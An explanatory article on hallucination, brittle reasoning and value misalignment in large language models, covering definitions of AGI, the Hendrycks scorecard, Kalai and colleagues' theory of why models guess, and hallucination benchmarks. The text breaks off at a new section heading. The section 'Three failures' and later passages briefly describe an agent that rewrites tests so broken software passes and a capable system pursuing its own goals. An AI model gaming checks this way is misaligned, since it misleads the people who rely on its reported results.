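# Hallucination, brittle reasoning and value misalignment in large language models as obstacles to general intelligence

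## How language models are built and what counts as general intelligence

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do software agents that write code or carry out research. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an AI system with the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. People in the industry disagree about whether language models have already reached it. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, largely agreed. Neither named a definition or a test, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, a scholarly association. Shane Legg, a co-founder of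 Google DeepMind, thought the announcement was premature, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026).

Language models have achieved a great deal. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, according to OpenAI figures listed in the AGI Society review. Yet language models still present falsehoods as fact, sometimes fail easy questions and occasionally act against their makers' intentions. How much these failures count against general intelligence depends partly on how the models work and partly on what the term means.

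### From raw text to a working assistant

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of alternatives.

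Those probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the network over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code, and at each position a training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Grammar, facts and the thread of an argument all help to predict the next word, so a network that predicts well has to learn a good deal about each. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so training teaches the network to predict widely repeated errors as well as widely repeated facts.

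Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write more questions, as on an exam sheet. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training it to imitate example conversations in which the assistant answers well. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. For open-ended requests, the scores come from human preferences or from a second model trained to predict them. In mathematics and programming, a computer can score each attempt automatically. The attempt gets a 1 if the final answer matches a known one or the code passes its tests, and a 0 otherwise. The computer can run these checks millions of times without a human judge, which is a large part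 of why models improved so quickly in these two subjects. However, the score reflects only what the check covers, so a right answer from a faulty argument still gets a 1.

Training on checkable tasks also favours a long chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The network performs a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so writing out steps lets it do more computation before answering. The written steps also leave partial results in the text, which the model can use when generating later tokens. A model may produce many thousands of reasoning tokens before it replies.

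When someone uses the finished model, the software normally samples the next token, which means drawing it at random in proportion to the probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. Two runs of the same question can differ at one early token and end in different answers. The parameters stay fixed during use, so a model does not learn lastingly from a conversation. It can use what a person tells it only while those words remain in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. A model can also use tools, such as search or code execution. It writes a command in an agreed format, and a surrounding program, often called a harness, runs the search or the code and adds the result to the text. A model that repeats this loop many times is called an agent.

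### Three failures

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes a request to describe the key strategy with which Napoleon won his South African campaign. Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa, but a model that hallucinates will describe the strategy anyway, fluently and with no sign of doubt.

A planning puzzle from the same work illustrates brittle reasoning. A traveller has fourteen days to visit Reykjavik, London and Bucharest, must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and can fly directly only between London and each of the other two cities. The solution is to fly from Reykjavik to London and then to Bucharest. A model with brittle reasoning might find that route on one run and, given exactly the same question on the next, put the traveller on a direct flight from Reykjavik to Bucharest. Such variation is common enough that *Measuring Progress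 Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the main sources of uncertainty in any score, especially for complex tasks with several steps.

Value misalignment is a different kind of problem, in which a skilled model reliably produces a result that nobody wanted. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to fix some software so that it passes its tests, and the agent might rewrite the tests so that the broken software passes.

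### Rival definitions of AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" predates large language models. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper about machines that rival the human brain. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud's work, for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. It has since gained other meanings, and at least four are now in use.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means the breadth of its skills and proficiency means their depth. The definition excludes physical skills and specialised professional know-how.

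In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill on new tasks. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, stresses how far this definition departs from any measure of performance. If two programs play chess equally well, but one needed ten million practice games and the other only fifty, a performance test cannot distinguish them, although the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests apply this idea with puzzles unlike anything in the training data. The best score on the third version under standard conditions rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 81.2% in November, according to figures collected in *Tycho* (2026). ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, nonetheless warns against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI.

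Shane Legg places AGI on a scale from "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, to "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including the creation of new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes his proposed test. The system must pass all the typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its details must search for weak points for months and find none. The DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that Legg helps direct, defines AGI near the upper end of Legg's scale, as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain.

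Economic definitions of AGI are based on work rather than the mind. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The software developer Simon Willison has traced how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft came to depend on determining when AGI had arrived, and the two companies reportedly considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject that kind of test because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Their objection works against a profit threshold but is weaker against the Charter's definition, because an iPhone cannot do most people's jobs.

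The same system can qualify as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. Aguilera Briones used six families of definition, and evidence from 2024 and 2025, to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the definition based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on human psychological testing, learning efficiency and graded levels of capability did not, and the economic definition could not be applied without data on how much labour the systems had replaced. The sixth position holds that the question has no yes-or-no answer. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise illustrates the disagreement more than it measures it. Even so, it explains how Huang and Legg could reach opposite conclusions about the same model in the same month.

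### The Hendrycks score

The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues has the most detailed scorecard of the four. It is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the framework behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many different tests to large numbers of people and finding which scores rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the resulting clusters into ten abilities worth ten points each, so a score of 100% means AGI. They then graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

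| Ability | A typical test item | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan the three-city trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
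| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; reject the Napoleon question | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The models score zero on memory storage because their parameters stay fixed during use. They retain nothing from an earlier conversation unless an outside program saves the text and feeds it back in.

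Avoiding hallucination is worth four of the ten points for memory retrieval. The other six are for fluency, the ease of producing ideas and names. Both models earned four points for fluency and none for avoiding hallucination. If GPT-5 had never hallucinated but had otherwise stayed the same, its total would have been 61%. Because hallucination can lower a model's total by at most four percentage points, the total gives little weight to the concern that invented facts are a central defect of language models.

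Researchers also disagree about whether outside help should count. Hendrycks and colleagues call a search tool a "capability contortion" when it makes up for unreliable recall, because the tool doesn't improve the model's own memory. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use and the parts are increasingly hard to separate. They admit that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness. AGI Society's review, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the third ARC-AGI test with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

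The scores in the table are out of date, and GPT-5's 57% does not show how models from late 2026 would score. In August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the results still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, relied on the 2025 figures. How GPT-5's total was calculated still matters, because any new total would raise the same questions.

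### Why critics want a measure that punishes gaps

GPT-5's overall score depends on which kind of average is used. Its ten scores are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3, which add up to 57 out of 100, an ordinary average of 57%. Their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero because one of the scores is zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds a critique on this difference. Adding scores up assumes that brilliance in one ability can pay for the absence of another. Fourati argues that minds and machines do not work like that: reasoning draws on working memory, learning draws on lasting storage, and the weakest part often limits the whole. The proposed remedy uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p,

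M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p),

where the s values are the ten scores. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest single score. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. On that measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%.

Fourati's table lists GPT-5's geometric mean as 16% rather than zero because the calculation replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. The result depends as much on that number as on GPT-5's performance; a number a thousand times smaller would halve it. Leaving the zeros in place makes the geometric mean too sensitive to small gains. If GPT-5 had scored a single point for memory storage, its ordinary average would have risen from 57% to 58% and its geometric mean from 0% to 49%. It seems unlikely that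 such a small improvement would bring a system halfway to general intelligence. Fourati also notes that GPT-5's results on the second ARC-AGI test, which were between 10% and 18%, are closer to 24% than to the table's total of 58%. But these percentages measure different things, and their closeness may be chance.

The underlying objection is still sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede it. They warn that a system with no memory storage could score 90% and still be disabled by amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total. The score for a single ability can also hide a severe weakness. GPT-5's 4 out of 10 for retrieval combines fair fluency with a zero for avoiding hallucination.

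*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) argues against the equal weights. Giving each of the ten abilities ten points assumes that they all matter equally, but research on human intelligence suggests that reasoning matters more than speed. Reynolds offers illustrative weights of 14% for reasoning, 6% for speed and 7% for each kind of long-term memory. However, changing the weights does little to expose the gaps in GPT-5's abilities. Reynolds's weights raise its total score to about 64%, because they shift points toward the subjects in which language models already do well.

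Reynolds's other, stronger complaint is that the scorecard records only one session. A model might score 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, but only the first score would be published. Reynolds proposes retesting after delays and under altered conditions to see whether the pattern of strengths holds, whether the system retains what people taught it and whether it corrects its own mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to reword questions, mainly to catch models that were trained on the test, but they award no points for consistency.

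None of the ten abilities covers values either. Some items are related, such as those testing whether a system can work out what another person believes or remember a user's preferences, but a skilled manipulator would do well on both. Burnell and colleagues propose a separate framework of ten faculties, which compares systems with a representative sample of adults. They explicitly distinguish what a system can do from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do, and they place alignment with human values among the propensities, outside the ten faculties.

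### Three senses of "obstacle"

A failure can be an obstacle to AGI because the model lacks an ability, has it but uses it unreliably, or applies it to the wrong goal. Repeated trials help distinguish these cases. A model that fails a task in all of 100 trials, however people phrase it, probably lacks the ability. If it succeeds in 60, it has the ability but is unreliable. If it does the task well when asked directly but does something else when left to work alone, it is applying its ability to the wrong goal, and more skill will not help.

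Missing, unreliable and misdirected abilities need different remedies. A missing ability, most obviously lasting memory, may require new training or a new design. Checks, retries and tools can overcome unreliability, provided that something outside the model can recognise a right answer. Correcting a misdirected ability requires changing what training rewards. Greater competence can make this problem worse, because a more capable agent finds more ways around its instructions.

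Brittle reasoning is mostly a problem of reliability, while value misalignment is mostly a problem of which goals the model pursues. Hallucination is harder to classify because it has several possible causes. A model may invent an answer because it never learned the fact, because it retrieves the fact only on some runs, or because training favoured confident guesses over admitting ignorance. A reader can't tell from the wrong answer alone which of these causes produced it.

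The three kinds of obstacle also matter to different degrees under these definitions of AGI. Under all of them, a missing ability counts against a system if it is broad enough. Unreliability matters most under Legg's test, in which people spend months looking for weak points, and under OpenAI's definition, because an autonomous worker that fails one time in ten is expensive to supervise. A single session with the Hendrycks scorecard may not reveal it. Value misalignment has little weight under any of the definitions. A system that outperformed people at most paid work while pursuing its own goals would meet OpenAI's definition, unless its misbehaviour spoiled the work, and it could also score 100% on the Hendrycks scorecard. By those standards, value misalignment makes AGI dangerous to use but does not prevent anyone from building it.

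## Why models state falsehoods with confidence

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different, incorrect title.

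"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable in a base model, even if every sentence in the training text is true. These errors persist in the finished assistant, it argues, because later training and testing reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

### Why a base model invents birthdays

People who write about someone's birthday usually give the date and rarely say that they don't know it. A base model learns to continue text in the same way, so after "Adam Kalai was born on" it predicts a date. If the training text never gave that date, the best prediction assigns each day a probability of about 1/365. This is a reasonable forecast, but the software then samples a single date, which will be wrong 364 times in 365, and prints it as plainly as it would print Einstein's birthday.

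Kalai and colleagues generalise this by comparing producing true statements with recognising them. Anyone who can reliably produce true statements can also tell them from false ones. So wherever true and false statements are hard to tell apart, a model that produces statements will make errors.

Let a finite set of plausible statements be divided into V, the |V| valid ones, and E, the |E| errors. Let p(x) be the probability of statement x in the training text and q(x) the probability that the base model produces it. Assume that the training text contains no errors. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it produces a statement in E.

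Now imagine a quiz in which each question is a statement to mark as valid or false. Half the time the statement comes from the training text, so it is valid. The other half of the time it is an error picked at random from E, with every error equally likely. The model's own probabilities can serve as answers to this quiz. Mark a statement "valid" if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and "false" otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of the quiz that this rule gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid"). The central result is

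err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the 1/|E| threshold and the total that the training text gives to the same statements.

For the proof, suppose the rule marks a false statement as valid. That statement appears in the quiz with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model produces it with probability greater than 1/|E|, the threshold for being marked valid. Every such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

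Suppose instead that the rule marks valid statements as false because the model gives them too little probability. Each adds p(x)/2 to err_iiv, so twice their sum is the share of the training text that lies below the threshold. The share of the model's own output below the threshold differs from this by at most δ. Only a little of that output can be valid, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| valid statements, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. Adding the two kinds of mistake together gives the bound.

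The bound is informative only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose statements above the threshold make up 70% of the training text but only 60% of the model's output, so that δ is 0.10. Multiplying the model's probability for each of those statements by a number s slightly above 1, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1, would lower the training penalty. As s starts to rise from 1, the penalty falls at a rate of exactly δ. If the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment, a remaining gap means that training has missed an easy improvement. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the base model was well calibrated, but reinforcement learning made its calibration worse.

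A small δ does not imply much knowledge. A model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would have a δ of zero and would be wrong nearly all the time.

### From one-off facts to an error rate

Suppose a share u of birthday questions concerns people whose dates never appeared in training. Even a model that remembers every date it has seen can do no better than a coin toss on the quiz for these people. Its err_iiv is then at least u/2, and doubling that gives u. The term |V|/|E| is only 2/364, or about half a percentage point, because each question has two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. So the model's error rate is at least roughly u.

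Developers can't directly count the facts missing from their training data, but they can estimate the share with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. A birthday statement removed at random from the data would be new to a model trained on the rest only if it were a one-off, meaning that no other statement gave that person's birthday. The share of one-offs among the birthday statements therefore estimates how often the next birthday question will be about someone new. If 20% are one-offs, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

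The full theorem also subtracts an allowance for chance, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, the allowance is 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model has a guaranteed minimum error rate of about 18%. With one million, the allowance is almost 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum drops below 8%. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple method that memorises the dates it has seen and picks the others at random. Its error rate is close to 20%, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

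The 20% figure is an illustration, and it assumes that questions come up in the same proportions as statements in the training text. Someone who asks only about famous people, whose birthdays appear many times in that text, will see far fewer errors. The argument also applies only to facts that follow no pattern. Spelling and grammar do follow patterns, which explains why a model that invents a birthday nearly always spells the month correctly.

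Models make errors when they lack facts, such as a person's birthday, but also when they can't represent what a task requires. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the previous two. After "was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", however much text it was trained on. DeepSeek-V3 had similar trouble counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and its answers were 2 or 3 across ten attempts. It receives the word as a few tokens, such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a chain of thought, spelled out the word and found the single D.

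### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could teach an assistant to say "I don't know" when it has no good answer. According to Kalai and colleagues, it often fails to because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability c of being right therefore earns c points on average. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so under this grading, guessing never scores worse than abstaining and sometimes scores better.

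When a benchmark gives no credit for abstaining, a model that always signals uncertainty honestly will rank below an otherwise identical model that guesses whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstention. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may earn less than a fair answer containing an invented fact. Reinforcement learning with automatic 1-or-0 scores creates the same incentive during training, because a lucky guess sometimes earns a 1 and an abstention never does.

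The survey shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much guessing it causes. Other parts of post-training reduce falsehoods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, has made models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Giving a model a search tool also helps, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

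As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose confidence targets. The instructions for each question would name a threshold t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A right answer would still earn 1 and "I don't know" would earn 0. For a model whose answer has probability c of being right, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c)·t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The version of the paper dated 4 September 2025 prints 2 for t = 0.75, but a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence, not 75%.) With t = 0.75, an answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.2 points on average, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2.

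India's engineering entrance exam, earlier versions of the American SAT and specialised hallucination tests have all penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes. First, tests should state the confidence threshold for answering, so that a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. If the penalty is hidden, its size can determine whether a cautious model or a bold one scores higher. Second, the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on should include these thresholds, because one more hallucination test would have little influence while dozens of other tests reward guessing.

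The scheme is crude in some respects, as the paper acknowledges. It treats a trivial slip and a dangerous falsehood as equally wrong, and it has no category for a hedged answer such as "some time in autumn". It also depends on developers agreeing to change the tests customers use to compare their products, and a company whose models guess well has little reason to agree.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

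Other researchers have argued that no improvement in training or testing can eliminate hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes this argument, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents related proofs that rest on different assumptions.

The best-known proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor invented to compare the sizes of infinite sets. The proof lists all the models in some class as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It defines the correct answer to s₀ as something other than the output of h₀, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than the output of h₁, and so on, so every model gets at least one question wrong. For each model to make infinitely many errors, the construction has to return to it infinitely often. The rule that Mohsin and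 colleagues print for this mistakenly returns to each model only once, but a schedule such as 0, then 0 and 1, then 0, 1 and 2, and so on, fixes the error.

The mathematics is sound, but the "correct answers" are defined only to contradict the models on the list. The argument doesn't involve birthdays, chemistry or any other fact that was settled before the models existed. A computer can work out those answers, so some program outside the list gets every question right. Abstaining doesn't help the models on the list. If h₅ outputs "I don't know" for s₅, the construction makes some other reply the correct one and counts the abstention as a hallucination.

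Mohsin and colleagues base another proof on the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every program. Suppose a model made only finitely many mistakes on such questions. Someone could then store the correct answers to those questions in a table, use the model for all the others, and so have the procedure that Turing ruled out. The model must therefore make infinitely many mistakes. These questions also come up in practice, as when programmers ask models whether a loop will ever end. But the proof considers only models that answer yes or no every time. A cautious system could run the program for a million steps, answer "yes" if it stopped, and otherwise say "I don't know". It would never state a falsehood, though it would leave many questions unanswered.

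A third argument is that a model of fixed size has limited capacity, while the number of possible sets of arbitrary facts grows far beyond what it can represent. No model can memorise every date and measurement in the world, so every model lacks some facts. This leads to false statements only if the model answers when it lacks the relevant fact.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their deliberately simple counterexample is a system that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates. It is consistent with their own bound, which allows a low error rate when δ is large, as it is for a system that refuses nearly everything and so produces text very unlike its training data.

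A system that could answer only from its database would be of little use. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and by Kalavasis and colleagues, showing that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Mohsin and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for undecidable questions, where refusing to answer leaves a model incomplete. The disagreement is therefore mostly over whether "I don't know" counts as a failure. If hallucination means a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, "I don't know" does not count as one, and the proofs allow for a model that rarely hallucinates. How much such a model could still answer depends on how well it can tell its good answers from its bad ones, which has to be tested by experiment.

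### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis designed the AA-Omniscience benchmark to measure guessing separately from knowledge. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and science (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). When it launched in November 2025, all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

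The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among only those questions the model did not answer correctly, which also include partial answers and refusals. In effect, it measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. A separate net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Since a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, this amounts to a confidence target of 50%.

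In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its AA-Omniscience benchmark, and it warns that most models' net scores fell as a result. Figures from before and after the change are therefore not comparable. On the current version, Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol.

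Those percentages are a poor measure of how much each model knows. For example, a hypothetical model might face 100 questions. It is 95% confident of its answer to 60 of them, 60% confident on another 20 and 10% confident on the last 20, and its confidence is perfectly calibrated. The first three rows of the table show this model with different rules for when to answer. The last row shows a second hypothetical model that knows very little.

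| Hypothetical model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable, answers everything | 71 | 29 | 0 | 100% | 42 |
| Knowledgeable, answers above 50% confidence | 69 | 11 | 20 | 35% | 58 |
| Knowledgeable, answers above 75% confidence | 57 | 3 | 40 | 7% | 54 |
| Knows little, declines almost everything | 10 | 4 | 86 | 4% | 6 |

The ignorant model has the lowest hallucination rate but by far the lowest net score. Real models show the same pattern. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the older version of the benchmark in September 2026, at 1%. On the current version, another very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

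A model can have a low hallucination rate and still answer many questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on AA-Omniscience when it came out in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and at its medium effort setting it shares the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. General ability also doesn't determine how much a model guesses. Gemini 4 Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra on the firm's overall intelligence index in September, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of its improvement over earlier Google models to fewer hallucinations.

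Even the most knowledgeable model often guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67, so about 12% of its answers are wrong. That is 12 of every 21 questions it doesn't get right, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. This rate is nearly as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's, but a user would get a false answer to only about one question in eight, and these are hard questions.

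The second row of the table also shows that a hallucination rate of zero is the wrong target. A perfectly calibrated model that answers whenever it is more likely right than wrong has a hallucination rate of 35%, because some of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are wrong. Reducing the rate to 7% lowers its net score, which might be acceptable for medical questions but not for a pub quiz.

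Developers may report very different figures. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra that the post first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model. Figures this far apart cannot measure the same thing, and a buyer can learn almost nothing from a percentage without knowing which questions were asked and what the denominator was. AA-Omniscience tests only recall of single facts, while other tests, such as HalluHard, examine longer conversations in which models can search the web.

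### What abstention costs

Every confidence threshold makes a model withhold some right answers. In the hypothetical case, refusing to answer below 50% confidence gives up 2 right answers and avoids 18 wrong ones, which is a good trade. Raising the threshold to 75% gives up another 12 right answers and avoids only 8 more wrong ones. The model drops its least reliable guesses first, so raising the threshold further gives up more right answers for each wrong one avoided.

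In September 2025, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, in a post accompanying the paper by Kalai and colleagues. o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. A leaderboard based on accuracy alone would rank o4-mini higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors. The models also differ in other ways, so the two-point drop in correct answers may not be due to abstention alone.

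Damani, Puri and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) by changing the reward in reinforcement learning. Their models had to state a confidence with each answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence lost 0.81 points, and the same answer given with 10% confidence lost only 0.01. Calibration improved substantially and accuracy did not fall, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse. A model trained this way still answers every question, but a user or a program can discard answers below the confidence the task requires. The number of right answers lost then depends on the threshold, as in the table, and the training itself adds little to that loss.

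Commercial models now also guess less, without having lost knowledge. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 36%. Artificial Analysis found that by September the rate for OpenAI's best model had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the test, while accuracy had risen slightly. OpenAI's own tests also showed improvement from one model to the next. Much of the guessing in earlier models was evidently avoidable, as the theory of Kalai and colleagues suggests, though these figures do not show whether a change in rewards reduced it.

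Developers can teach a model the missing facts instead of teaching it to abstain, but this can increase hallucination. Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that further training on new information at first lowered the rate of hallucination and later raised it.

### When the model has the facts

Abstention helps when a model is unsure, but much less when it is confidently wrong about something it could have got right. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that many hallucinations are of this second kind, and that they occur when a common association from the training text overrides a decisive detail in the question.

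One example is the question of whether a customer should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because that is the usual advice in text about short distances, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Another example is a question about whether a description fits Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The question includes the fact that the physicist did not formulate special relativity, but a model may still choose Einstein because relativity and Einstein appear together so often.

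To test the idea, they built TrapQA, a two-part set of questions, and ran it without web search or other tools. The first part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a short biography that could fit either person and one fact that rules out one of them. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% in the setting that relied most on the models' own recall. Models often chose the wrong scientist despite correctly answering separate questions about the relevant facts, so ignorance cannot explain all the errors.

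The second part has 500 everyday choices like the car wash. Gemini got 3.6% of them wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. A GPT model wrote the scenarios, which may have made them harder for some models than for others, so the ranking matters less than the fact that all four made such errors.

Hu and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They suppose that a question activates two competing associations, a correct one and a shortcut. The odds that the model gives the shortcut answer are then at least roughly the ratio of how often the two associations occur in pretraining. If the shortcut is ten times as common, the odds favor it by about ten to one. But the derivation assumes that the wording of the question does not change the relative plausibility of the two associations. That comes close to assuming the result, since a model that ignores the decisive detail will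 fall back on what is common. The theorem therefore describes how a model behaves when it overlooks a detail, but does not explain why it overlooks it. Hu and colleagues accept that the assumption fails when a model has seen the two associations together in training and learned which one matters. They also inferred the competition from the models' answers and did not observe it inside the network.

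The separate questions about facts are the stronger evidence, and they show a limit of confidence targets. A threshold works only if the model's confidence is low when its answer is wrong, and a strong association can make the model confident in a wrong answer. TrapQA makes models choose between two options, so it doesn't measure how often they would decline to answer if they could. But seeing that a car wash requires a car takes no rare knowledge, so getting that question wrong looks more like a failure to reason from what the question says than a gap in knowledge.

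## Why models fail easy questions and unfamiliar tasks

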